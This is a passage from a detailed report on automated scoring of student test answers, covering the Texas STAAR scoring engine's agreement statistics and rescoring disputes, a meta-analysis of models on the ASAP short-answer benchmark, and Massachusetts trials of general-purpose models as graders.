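In the random sample, human-human QWK ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on the editing questions and from 0.68 to 0.85 on the reading questions. The engine's range was also higher on editing (0.86 to 0.96) than on reading (0.74 to 0.84). Some of the difference in exact agreement comes from the shorter scale on the editing questions. But the reading rubric also requires more judgement, because scorers must decide how much a twelve-year-old should quote for the evidence to count as complete, whereas it is usually clear whether a sentence is complete.

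The overall average of 0.86 therefore describes neither kind of question well. The 0.80, and the results for the individual questions behind it, better show how the engine handles explanations of a text.

### What counts as a pass

Cambium evaluated its own engine against three criteria for short answers. Exact agreement between the engine and the final human score could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below human-human agreement. QWK could be no more than 0.10 below the human-human figure, and SMD had to be between -0.15 and 0.15. The QWK and SMD limits come from the 2012 thresholds. All 16 questions met all three criteria on the random sample.

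Cambium applied the 2012 minimum QWK of 0.70 to essays but not to short answers. On one grade 4 reading question, two people gave the same score to only 68 percent of answers and had a QWK of 0.68. The engine passed easily with a QWK of 0.74, but without the minimum it could have passed with one as low as 0.58.

The engine agreed with people less than they agreed with each other on only one question, a grade 10 reading question. Two people had a QWK of 0.85 on it, the highest for any reading question, and the engine had 0.81. By Cambium's criteria, the engine did best, relative to people, on questions like the grade 4 one and worst on the grade 10 one. But the published averages, standard deviations and QWKs imply that the engine had a PRMSE of roughly 0.70 on the grade 4 question and 0.74 on the grade 10 question, so it predicted true scores about equally well on both. By the same calculation,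 a single person would have had a PRMSE of only 0.53 on the grade 4 question but 0.82 on the grade 10 question. The engine looked better on the grade 4 question because the human scorers were less consistent there. Loukina and colleagues found the same effect in simulated data.

### Why the engine matches people better than they match each other

The human-human figures compare two readers' individual scores. The engine's figures compare its scores with the final human scores, which an expert decided if two readers disagreed about a short answer. Cambium also trained the final short-answer models on resolved scores, so they would learn from the best scores available.

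Resolution can explain only a small part of the engine's lead, though. A second reader scored about 22 percent of the short answers in the random sample, and experts settled the scores for roughly 4 percent of the whole sample. Nearly all the other final scores were the first reader's.

The main reason is probably that the engine learned from thousands of scores by many different people. Suppose three in four scorers would give 1 point to the lemonade answer about moisture that "sticks" to the glass, and the rest would give it 2. Two random scorers would agree on it 62.5 percent of the time. An engine that had learned to give the most common score would always give 1 and would agree with a random scorer 75 percent of the time. Even an engine that predicted true scores perfectly would have had a QWK of only about 0.88 with individual scorers on the reading questions. The actual engine's QWK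 was 0.80, compared with 0.77 between two human scorers.

### The two test samples

The agency's report gives results for the retrained engine on two sets of answers. Cambium held the smaller set back from the retraining data. The engine's exact agreement with the final human score on this set averaged 87.8 percent, 3 percentage points higher than agreement between human scorers.

A footnote weakens that result, because it shows that the retraining data "consisted primarily of responses in which the two human raters agreed", which inflated human-human agreement. Cambium therefore took its human-human figures for short answers from the full random sample. But the engine's figures still came from the held-back answers, which must have included fewer borderline cases, so the engine had an easier set of answers than the people did. The report gives no reason why the retraining data contained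 so few disagreements. Perhaps the answers that needed an expert were not ready in time.

The full random sample is the better test because it represents ordinary answers, including those on which people disagree. The engine's lead in exact agreement there is 2.3 points instead of 3. However, 29 percent of the sample's short answers had gone into the retraining data. Cambium used 85 percent of those to build the engine and held back the rest, so the engine had been trained on about a quarter of the answers in the sample. This probably raised its agreement a little. But even if the engine had reproduced every score it was trained on, which is very unlikely, its exact agreement on the answers outside the retraining data would have averaged about 83 percent, compared with 85 percent for two people. The engine may not agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but it can't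 agree much less often.

### Two near misses

The grade 10 reading question failed one criterion on the held-back answers. The engine matched the final human score on 77.0 percent of them, 7.1 points below human-human agreement. On the random sample, it matched 79.5 percent, and the gap of 4.6 points was just small enough to pass. That pass is not very secure, because 29 percent of the question's random sample had also been in the retraining data, which may account for some of the improvement.

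On a grade 3 reading question, the engine scored more generously than people did. It gave an average of 0.91 points and people gave 0.81, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The engine gave zero to 34 percent of the answers and full marks to 25 percent, while people gave zero to 39 percent and full marks to 21 percent. Exact agreement and QWK were both slightly higher between the engine and a person than between two people, so neither measure would have shown this difference. The question passed because the difference was below the limit of 0.15 standard deviations, but a student whose answer went to the engine still had a small advantage over one whose answer went to a person.

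On most questions, the engine's average score was within 0.02 points of the human average. It was lower than the human average only on the grade 10 reading question.

### Low-confidence answers

The engine did much worse on answers it scored with low confidence. Its QWK averaged 0.61 on these answers, compared with 0.86 in the random sample. Human-human QWK fell less, from 0.82 to 0.69. On the grade 10 reading question, the engine matched the final human score on 60 percent of low-confidence answers, while two human scorers matched each other on 77 percent. On average, the engine scored low-confidence answers too low in grades 7 and 10 (by 0.33 and 0.37 standard deviations) and too high in grade 3 (by 0.30).

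These are good results for the routing, which is meant to find answers that the engine scores badly. Students did not receive the engine's scores for those answers. If low-confidence answers made up their usual share of the random sample, the engine would have matched the human score on about 90 percent of the other short answers, the kind it scored on its own.

However, sending an answer to a person does not guarantee a reliable score. Most low-confidence answers had only one human reader. When a second person read one, the two scores differed 21 percent of the time, and 31 percent of the time on the reading questions.

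### Results for groups of students

The agency's report also breaks down the random sample by seven overlapping groups: girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Every editing question met all three criteria for every group. The only failures on the reading questions were on the grade 10 question, where exact agreement was 5.5 points below the human-human figure for boys and 5.8 points below it for emergent bilingual students.

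Average QWK for emergent bilingual students was 0.91 on editing and 0.80 on reading, almost the same as for students overall. The engine's average scores for them were within 0.02 standard deviations of the human averages. There is little sign that the engine scored any of these groups differently than people did. But these statistics can't reveal a bias that the engine shares with human scorers, such as marking down good reading answers for awkward English. The breakdown also has no separate figures for students in special education.

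A bill before the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed stricter checks, letting the state use automated scoring only after a body with no ties to the agency or the developer certified that the method was valid, reliable and free of measurable bias against certain groups, including students eligible for special education.

### Zeros and a lawsuit

Public criticism began with the first tests that the engine scored. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, states that about 8 in 10 written responses on the autumn 2023 English II test received a zero. In the spring, when people scored every response, only about a quarter did. The agency replied that many students who take the test in autumn are retaking it after an earlier low score. NBC DFW reported that officials also pointed to the rubric, which gives an off-topic essay a zero even if its grammar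 is perfect. Fort Worth's superintendent was unconvinced because the district's other tests showed students making good progress.

The spring 2024 results allow a fairer comparison, since people and the engine scored the same essays. On the ideas part of the score, the engine gave fewer zeros than people did for each of the eight essay questions. On English II, it gave zeros to 21 percent of essays, compared with 23 percent for people. These figures exclude the automatic zeros and come from a later test and a retrained engine, so they can't rule out a problem in December 2023, but they are evidence against the idea that the engine was generally harsher. Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* also lists the claim that the engine "rates harder than human scorers" as a misconception.

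A group of school districts argued in their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the state's education commissioner had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that the scores remained valid and reliable. They lost on appeal in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes the chief justice's opinion that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is a fair point about a single answer, but it is weaker for large numbers of answers, because people set the standard that the engine is supposed to reproduce. If human scores for a random sample were consistently higher than the engine's, the engine would be too harsh by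 that standard.

### The rise in rescoring requests

Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. The engine had originally given 58 percent of those scores, and people had given the rest.

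Dallas, one of the districts most active in requesting rescores, submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34 percent came back with higher scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which draws on the Texas Tribune's reporting. The year before, scores had risen on 35 percent of the tests it submitted, and the superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told reporters, "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." News-Journal describes a Dallas high school that submitted 59 students' tests in 2025. Scores rose for 22 of them, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it, which spared some of them a remedial class.

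The agency argues that the changes reflect the "inherent variability in evaluating writing", not a fault in automated scoring, and that districts choose tests whose scores are likely to change. It also says that less than 0.5 percent of written responses on the 2026 reading tests received a new score. Its spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

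Some critics accept that scores vary but think this makes the state's use of them harder to justify. Michelle Rinehart, a superintendent in West Texas, objected that the state's A-F school ratings make no allowance for error in the scores. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the growing number of requests as evidence of a "trust problem", whether a machine or a person assigned the scores.

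### What the rescoring figures can show

The share of reviewed scores that rise is not an error rate, because districts choose which tests to submit for review. They have a reason to choose carefully, since each request costs $50 if the score doesn't change. The agency also doesn't lower scores on review, so a test that originally received too many points keeps them.

Under these rules, many scores would rise even if the engine worked properly. Two people disagreed on 24 percent of the reading answers in the 2024 random sample. If neither was harsher than the other, a second reading would have been higher about 12 percent of the time. Essays are scored on longer scales, so their scores have more room to change. The engine's scores differed from the human ones on 42 percent of essays for conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation) and on 46 percent for ideas. Because the averages were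 similar, roughly half of those differences would have favoured the student, which is more than one essay in five on each part. About 21 percent of the 2026 requests led to a higher score, which isn't surprising and is perhaps even low for tests that districts had chosen. However, the 2024 questions may be a poor guide to the 2026 ones.

Machine scores made up 58 percent of the increases. If the engine still assigned about 72 percent of all scores in 2026, machine scores were underrepresented among the increases, and human scores were almost twice as likely to go up.

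This does not show that the engine is more accurate than people, because people receive the low-confidence answers, which are harder to score consistently. Districts may also have challenged human and machine scores at different rates, and the published figures don't include the number of requests for each. A single test can also include both kinds of score, which makes the counts harder to interpret.

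The agency's figure of less than 0.5 percent has the opposite weakness, because nobody knows how many of the unreviewed scores would have changed on review. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in 2026, and districts requested reviews for only about 2 percent of them.

The grade 3 results are harder to explain as ordinary variation. In 2025, about 70 percent of the grade 3 tests that districts submitted across the state came back with higher scores, compared with 28 percent of all submitted tests. Dallas submitted about 450, and 85 percent went up, nearly 40 percent of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Districts could get high figures by choosing carefully which tests to submit, but they would have to have chosen far more carefully in grade 3 than in other grades. The original scoring of that year's grade 3 essay was probably faulty. The engine may have been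 responsible, but the published figures don't separate its grade 3 scores from human ones. In 2024, the engine scored conventions on the grade 3 essay somewhat more harshly than people did, giving full marks to 9 percent of students when people gave them to 16 percent. The essay question was different that year, and the engine's scoring of it passed with an SMD of 0.10.

Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in a separate correction in September 2026, after experts reviewed answers of a word or phrase, which the engine does not score. The requested reviews led to about half as many increases.

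The agency could resolve much of the dispute by publishing data from its own scoring process. Each year's random sample should show how often people score answers higher than the engine does and how often they score them lower. Districts don't choose the answers in the sample, and no rule prevents people from giving a lower score. The 2025 figures, especially for grade 3, would be much more informative than the number of successful requests.

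Instead, the state has expanded rescoring. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, human scorers automatically rescore the essay of any student who is within one point of the next performance level. A new state law will require automatic rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This helps students whose families or districts would not risk the $50. But it does not correct the results of students who land just above a boundary because a scorer or the engine scored their essays too high. Correcting errors only below a boundary will tend to raise the share of students who pass, even if their writing does not improve.

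## The ASAP short-answer benchmark: 890 results on ten questions

Comparing models from many developers requires answers that anyone can download, and much of the research uses a set from a 2012 competition. The Hewlett Foundation offered $100,000 for software that could accurately score answers under 150 words. According to Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Launches Prize for Short Answer Scoring*, the aim was to shift state tests away from multiple choice and towards critical thinking. The competition was the second phase of the Automated Student Assessment Prize, so researchers call the dataset ASAP-SAS, where SAS stands for short-answer scoring.

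The ASAP short-answer benchmark contains about 22,000 answers that American high-school students wrote to ten state-test questions. Five questions are about science, three about informational texts and two about literature. Two people scored each answer from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3. Developers can train a model on 1,300 to 1,800 scored answers per question and test it on another 300 to 600.

### Question 7 and its rubric

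For question 7, students read an 876-word story and name one trait that a character called Rose shows in her conversations with Anna or Aunt Kolab. They also have to support the trait with one detail from the story. In outline, the rubric is:

- 2 points: the student names an acceptable trait and gives a detail that supports it.
- 1 point: the student names an acceptable trait but gives no acceptable detail.
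- 0 points: the student names no acceptable trait, even if the detail is accurate.

The table shows human-human QWK and the QWK of three models for all ten questions. The first three columns of figures come from *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), in which Kim, Hardy and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the rubric and ten sample answers for each possible score, and fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model from Google. The last column comes from *ALICE* (2026), in which Sun, Gombert and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on all ten questions together.

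| Question | Subject | Two people | GPT-4.1, prompted | BERT, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Science | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 5 | Science | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Science | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Science | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Informational text | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
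| 4 | Informational text | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 9 | Informational text | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 7 | Literature | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Literature | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Llama meets both 2012 QWK thresholds (at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below human-human agreement) on seven questions, though only narrowly on one of them. GPT-4.1 meets both only on question 9.

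Human scorers agreed with each other most on question 7, but this was also where all three models fell furthest behind them. Michael Hardy, an education researcher at Stanford, ran small informal tests to find out why. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, he reports that models often accepted answers that described Rose as "frustrated" or "helping". Human scorers gave these answers no credit because the words describe an emotion or an action in one scene rather than a lasting trait.

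### How Hardy collected the results

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (March 2026) is mainly a meta-analysis, a statistical study that combines the results of earlier ones. Hardy searched five databases for the dataset's name and found 205 different papers. Of these, 92 used a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT and Llama, and 75 of those tested one on the dataset in some way. To qualify, a study had to report QWK for all ten questions or publish the data needed to calculate it, and 65 studies did not.

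Hardy suspects that many researchers were hiding poor results, since those who reported only some of the questions tended to leave out the ones that models find hardest. The exclusions probably make the remaining results less biased, but they also leave very few studies. The published counts are inconsistent from this point. Subtracting 65 from 75 leaves ten studies, but the paper gives nine. It then removes three more, which should leave six, yet the final data come from eight.

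Each result is the QWK of one model, set up in one way, on one question in one study, so testing a model with one prompt on all ten questions produces ten results. The eight studies produced 890 results, of which 360 came from one study by Sivakumar and colleagues, all from prompted models. The median QWK in that study was 0.45, while the medians in the other seven ranged from 0.61 to 0.76.

That study's scores for question 3 match the human scores no better than chance, probably because the researchers paired answers with the wrong scores. Hardy reports removing the faulty results, but the main analysis still seems to include them, because each of the study's six models contributes 60 results, which can't be divided evenly among the nine remaining questions.

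### The statistical model

Hardy first transformed each QWK with a standard formula, Fisher's z:

transformed QWK = ½ × ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where QWK values bunch up because they can't exceed 1. An improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 becomes 0.07 in transformed units, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 becomes 0.36.

A regression then estimated how the transformed QWK varied with six characteristics:

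- whether the model is a decoder, like GPT
- the number of parameters in the model, on a logarithmic scale
- the method the model uses to split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words
- the number of different tokens in its vocabulary, and the square of that number
- whether the question is about reading or science
- human-human QWK on the question, also transformed

The 890 results aren't independent, because results from the same study or the same model tend to resemble each other, so the analysis includes random effects. In the most flexible version, each study, model and training method has its own adjustment for each of the ten questions, so GPT-4, for example, can be unusually good on question 5 and unusually bad on question 7. Eight studies provide little information for estimating so many adjustments, so Hardy also fitted this version with a Bayesian method, which pulls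 extreme estimates back towards plausible values.

### Human agreement and model agreement

Hardy found no relation between how well human scorers agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with them. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a 95 percent interval from −0.27 to 0.28.

Question 7 shows that a question can be easy for people to score and hard for models. But the general finding is weak, because the analysis has only ten values of human-human agreement, however many models researchers test. The pattern also depends on the model. In the table above, the correlation between GPT-4.1's QWK and human-human QWK is −0.22, or 0.21 without question 7. The fine-tuned Llama did tend to score better on questions where people agreed more, with a correlation of 0.66 across all ten questions. Hardy's regression removes some of this tendency because it separates reading from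 science before estimating the effect of human agreement, and people agreed more on science.

### Reading and science

Models agreed with people less on reading questions than on science questions in every version of the analysis. The effect was about −0.21 in transformed units, enough to lower a QWK of 0.78 to 0.68. Hardy's explanation is that scoring a reading question requires interpreting what a student has understood, while science answers more often contain expected facts or terms.

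The table shows different results for the two kinds of reading question, though. On informational texts, the fine-tuned Llama averaged 0.75, but human scorers averaged only 0.79, so there was little room to do better. On literature, Llama averaged 0.73 and human scorers 0.91. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.67 on both informational texts and science, but 0.45 on literature. The evidence that models struggle with meaning therefore comes mostly from two literature questions, and for GPT-4.1 largely from one.

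### What the gap of 0.37 means

The finding that attracts the most attention concerns two types of model, encoders and decoders. An encoder, such as BERT, processes a whole text at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. Developers train it to fill in hidden words. A decoder, such as GPT-4 or Llama, processes text from left to right, and developers train it to predict the next word. When a decoder processes "moisture" in the lemonade answer, it has not yet reached "sticks", whereas an encoder can use each word to interpret the other. But by the end of the answer, a decoder has processed both.

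The abstract of *Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives the decoders' disadvantage as 0.37, "a substantial difference in agreement with humans". This sounds like a difference in QWK, but it isn't one. The regression put the gap at 0.39 in transformed units, and reversing Fisher's formula on that number alone gives 0.37. The gap in QWK depends on the starting point:

| Encoder's QWK | Equivalent decoder's QWK | Gap |
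|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Good encoders score close to 0.78 on this dataset, so the gap of 0.20 estimated from that starting score is the most useful figure. It is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.41.

Other versions of the analysis give smaller gaps. When Hardy fitted the same model with a conventional method, the figure comparable to 0.37 was 0.14, and its interval included zero. Hardy also repeated the analysis without Sivakumar and colleagues' study and another that had some results near chance. Nine models fitted to the remaining 490 results gave figures between 0.14 and 0.28, and only one had an interval that excluded zero. Hardy advises readers to consider the direction of the effects but not their size.

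### Architecture or fine-tuning

Hardy explains the gap by arguing that predicting the next word rewards fluent text and familiar patterns, while scoring requires applying a fixed rule to what a student means. A simpler possible explanation is fine-tuning. Researchers used fine-tuned models for all of the roughly 320 encoder results, but for fewer than 100 of the roughly 570 decoder results, and only prompted the models for the rest. The regression adjusts for training method, but with no prompted encoders and so few fine-tuned decoders, it can hardly separate the effect of architecture from that of fine-tuning.

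Comparisons in which both types are fine-tuned on the same answers are more informative, and they show no disadvantage for decoders. In Kim and colleagues' tests, BERT averaged 0.75, the newer encoder DeBERTa 0.76, and the decoder Llama-3.1-8B 0.76, or 0.78 when its input included the rubric. GPT-4.1, which was only prompted, averaged 0.63. Sun and colleagues trained encoders and decoders with the same method, and the decoders did better. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.79, compared with 0.74 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa, a related encoder. These Llama models are many times larger than the encoders, so the results don't prove that decoders are better, but they are evidence against the idea that next-word training makes decoders unsuitable for scoring.

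A further experiment gives Hardy's explanation some support. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026), the same team fine-tuned some decoders to write the score as text. Others produced no text and instead used an added layer to rate how well each level of the rubric fitted the answer. The team measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives every score level equal weight and has a maximum of 100. Llama-3.2-3B reached 74.3 when it wrote the score and 78.7 to 80.7 with the added layer, depending on the version. The difference was much larger for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 56.1 when it wrote the score and 76.7 to 77.8 with the added layer. Writing a score one token at a time does seem to be a poor way of producing it. But the models with the added layer had gone through the same next-word training, so that training had not prevented them from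 learning to score.

### Local scoring conventions

Fine-tuning may help because it shows a model how a particular group of people scored. The rubric for question 7 requires a trait but doesn't state that "frustrated" doesn't count as one. The human scorers probably learned this in training. A fine-tuned model can learn the same convention from more than 1,400 scored answers, while a prompted model has only the rubric and a few examples.

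Kim and colleagues tested a hybrid method that fits this account. GPT-4.1 listed 15 ideas that students expressed in their answers, or 30 for question 7. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked which ideas each answer contained. A simple statistical model learned from human scores how much each idea should count. This method averaged 0.72, compared with 0.63 when GPT-4.1 assigned scores itself. On question 7, it reached 0.61 instead of 0.34. The prompted model could apparently recognise much of the relevant content in an answer but did not weigh it as the human scorers had. Splitting the task into small checks may also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

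Local conventions can't explain the whole gap, since even fine-tuned models stayed about 0.2 below human-human agreement on question 7. Hardy also tried explaining in the prompt how traits differ from emotions, supplying the whole story, and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but saw little improvement. Those trials were informal, and Hardy gives no figures for them.

### The best results and the missing models

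Fine-tuned language models have improved little on older systems on this dataset. A 2015 system listed by Sun and colleagues, which used word overlap and similarity of meaning, averaged 0.76 across the ten questions. AutoSAS, a 2019 system that also relied on hand-chosen features, averaged 0.79. The best result found for a single fine-tuned language model is also 0.79, from Llama-3.2-3B in October 2026. AutoSAS may not be a reliable point of comparison, since Kim and colleagues got an average of only 0.56 when they ran it themselves.

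The best prompted results on all ten questions are considerably lower and come from older models. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.63 in 2025. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that GPT-4's QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 across questions in a 2024 study by Jiang and Bosch. The median of the 2024 study's 60 results in Hardy's data is also 0.63.

There seems to be no complete set of results for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, or for their predecessors. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) covers GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but on a different set of biology answers. Most of the prompted results in the meta-analysis come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and two models from Mistral. These results can't show how closely current models would agree with human scorers, and newer prompted models have agreed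 closely with them on state-test answers from Massachusetts.

One newer result is too strange to fill the gap. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini had a QWK of 0.05 on question 1 with the original rubric and matched the human score on only 7.8 percent of answers. Picking one of the four possible scores at random would match 25 percent. GPT-4.1, an older model, had a QWK of 0.69 on the same question, so the most likely cause of GPT-5-mini's low agreement is a fault in the set-up. Repeatedly rewriting the rubric with the paper's method raised GPT-5-mini's QWK to 0.20, but this is little evidence of how well the model can score.

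### Sensitivity to the prompt

Weak prompts could also account for part of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models. In Jiang and Bosch's study, prompts that included scored examples beat prompts that asked GPT-4 to reason through intermediate steps by 0.08. But examples do not seem to help reliably. Hardy cites another study in which adding more of them did not improve any GPT model and often made the scores worse.

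Seuti and Ray Choudhury tried six types of prompt with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 14 datasets, including this one. They concluded that prompt type affected agreement more than anything else. Prompts that combined general scoring principles with five scored examples generally worked best. The choice of examples mattered much less, at least for essays from the first ASAP competition, where each model's QWK had a standard deviation of about 0.01 or less across three random sets of examples. Taking examples from a different dataset was riskier. Llama 4 Scout lost 96 percent of its QWK on those essays when its examples came from a later ASAP essay collection.

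In July 2024, Hardy tested whether mentioning a child's race changed the output of a Khan Academy tool that drafts education plans for children with disabilities. The same request produced an identical plan each time, but adding a space or two produced a different one. Hardy used such spaces to generate many plans for an imaginary third-grader who was struggling in maths, otherwise changing only whether the request described the child as Black, Hispanic or White. Hardy then removed duplicates and a few plans for the wrong grade and subject, leaving 69. Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher appeared in 81 percent of the 21 plans for White children, 43 percent of the 23 for Hispanic children and 28 percent of the 25 for Black children. Chance does not easily explain that difference, although Hardy compared many types of support and the plans were close variants of one request. The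 tool wrote plans rather than scoring answers, so the result shows only that a racial label can affect a model's output in schoolwork.

### Changing one word about race

Hardy's scoring demonstration is much smaller. On 1 May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT a third-grader's story about astronauts and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. The prompt described the writer as a "White" student in one run and a "Black" student in the other, with everything else the same. The "White" student received 1 point and the "Black" student 0. The feedback mentioned "several" errors for the "White" student and "numerous" errors for the "Black" student.

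The sample was one story, with one run for each word, and the story was not from the ASAP dataset. Because a model's scores can vary between runs, a single pair of scores can't show that the word caused the difference, how often such differences occur, or how large they are on average. Hardy presents the example as a demonstration of how easily bias can appear, but makes a stronger claim in the abstract, that language models "demonstrate racial discrimination" in education. Testing that claim for scoring would require hundreds of answers, each scored many times with each word.

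## Massachusetts: general-purpose models scoring state-test answers

Most of the prompted models in the ASAP results came out in 2024 or earlier. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) tested four prompted models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models scored 822 student answers to 166 questions from the 2021 to 2025 Massachusetts state tests, known as MCAS.

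### What each model received

For each question, the team assembled a "grading bundle" containing the full question, the official rubric, example answers at different scores, and scoring instructions that warned against leniency. Software turned the student's answer into text, or used image analysis if it was handwritten. The model then compared the answer with the rubric and examples, gave a score and wrote feedback. It received one student's answer at a time, with the same bundle for every answer to a given question. The study evaluates only the scores.

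The examples matter because the rubrics can be vague. One grade 8 science question asks how blending into its surroundings helps a snowshoe hare survive, and how the hare population will change as the environment does. Under the state education department's *2025 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guide*, an answer earns 3 points for explaining both clearly, 2 for "a partial understanding of natural selection" and 1 for "a minimal understanding". A model can't determine from this wording alone how to distinguish a partial understanding from a minimal one.

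The team credits the bundle for much of the models' success but never ran the models without the examples or the rubric, so the study can't show how much either one helped.

### Results by subject

Essays in English receive separate scores for ideas and conventions, as in Texas. Each model's cell in the table gives exact agreement with the official score, then QWK. The second column shows how often two scorers gave the same score on the state's 2023 tests, as a range across grades and question types. These figures come from Massachusetts DESE's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report*. For some essays, one of the two scorers was a scoring engine.

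| Subject | Two scorers, 2023 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79–91% | 83.9%, 0.95 | 66.1%, 0.87 | 53.9%, 0.81 | 61.2%, 0.83 |
| Science | 69–76% | 58.2%, 0.83 | 54.9%, not given | 54.4%, 0.82 | 58.4%, 0.83 |
| English, ideas | 64–72% | 40.6%, 0.79 | 26.4%, 0.56 | 51.3%, 0.89 | 52.0%, 0.84 |
| English, conventions | 67–79% | 30.9%, 0.50 | 26.6%, 0.39 | 44.0%, 0.76 | 50.6%, 0.78 |

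GPT-5 had the best mathematics result by a wide margin. It gave the official score to 229 of 273 answers and was off by one point on 42 and by two points on 2. In English, both Claude models did better than GPT-5. The differences between the two Claude models in English are small enough to be due to chance, since each scored fewer than 130 essays.

Every model had trouble scoring conventions. This may be partly due to local scoring habits, like the ones that made "frustrated" an unacceptable trait on the ASAP benchmark. In the state's guide to a grade 8 essay question, one sample essay has only a few minor errors but scores 2 out of 3 for conventions, because it is too brief to show more than "mostly consistent control". A model could easily give the same essay a 3 because it has so few errors.

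### How QWK can be high when four in ten scores differ

In science, GPT-5's score differed from the official one on 42 percent of answers, yet its QWK was 0.83 because nearly all of the differences were small. Of its 158 scores, 92 were exact, 60 were one point off and 6 were further off. The study's "adjacent agreement" of 96.2 percent includes the exact matches. The average squared difference was 0.58, whereas a QWK of 0.83 implies that it would have been about 3.4 if the same scores had been paired at random.

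QWK = 1 − 0.58/3.4 = 0.83

The random figure is large because the answers ranged from worthless to excellent, so random pairs of scores would often be two or three points apart. GPT-5 was good at telling weak answers from strong ones, which raises QWK, but much worse at choosing between neighbouring scores. On the hare question, one point is a third of the marks, and the difference between 2 and 3 is whether the student has fully explained natural selection. A teacher needs that distinction to know which students to reteach.

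### Where the answers probably came from

The study doesn't name the source of its 822 answers, but the numbers fit the samples that Massachusetts publishes each year. The state puts the rubric and several real student answers for each question in a single PDF, as Massachusetts DESE's *Using the 2025 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guides Online Tool* explains. With few exceptions, these answers include at least two with the highest score, according to DESE's *2026 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guides* (2026).

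| Subject | Answers per question in the study | Answers in sample PDFs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 6 |
| Science | 4.1 | 3 or 5 |
| English | 6.7 | 7 |

The PDFs in the table are for a mathematics question, the essay question above, the hare question and a 2-point science question, all from grade 8. In mathematics, one answer at each score would give five answers per question in most grades and four in grade 3, where the scale is shorter, for an average of about 4.9. In English, the study seems to have used nearly the whole published set.

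The number of questions also fits. Massachusetts DESE (2021) lists samples for two grade 7 mathematics questions, and Massachusetts DESE (2025) lists samples for two grade 8 questions. Two questions in each of seven grades over five years would make 70, close to the study's 68.

### How published samples change the results

A set with one or two answers at every score contains far more very good and very bad answers than most classes do, and this wider spread raises QWK by an amount that depends on the subject. The variance of all students' scores can be estimated from the state's 2023 agreement rates and correlations. It was about 90 percent of what an even spread would give in mathematics and about 80 percent in science, so an even sample would not raise QWK much in those subjects.

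Essay scores for ideas, by contrast, had only about half the variance across the state that evenly spread scores would have. If the models made errors of the same size on ordinary essays, Claude Sonnet 4's QWK for ideas would drop from 0.89 to about 0.78, and GPT-5's from 0.79 to about 0.57. The study's results also suggest that its essay scores were unusually spread out, since Sonnet 4's errors and QWK for ideas imply a variance of about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 across the state.

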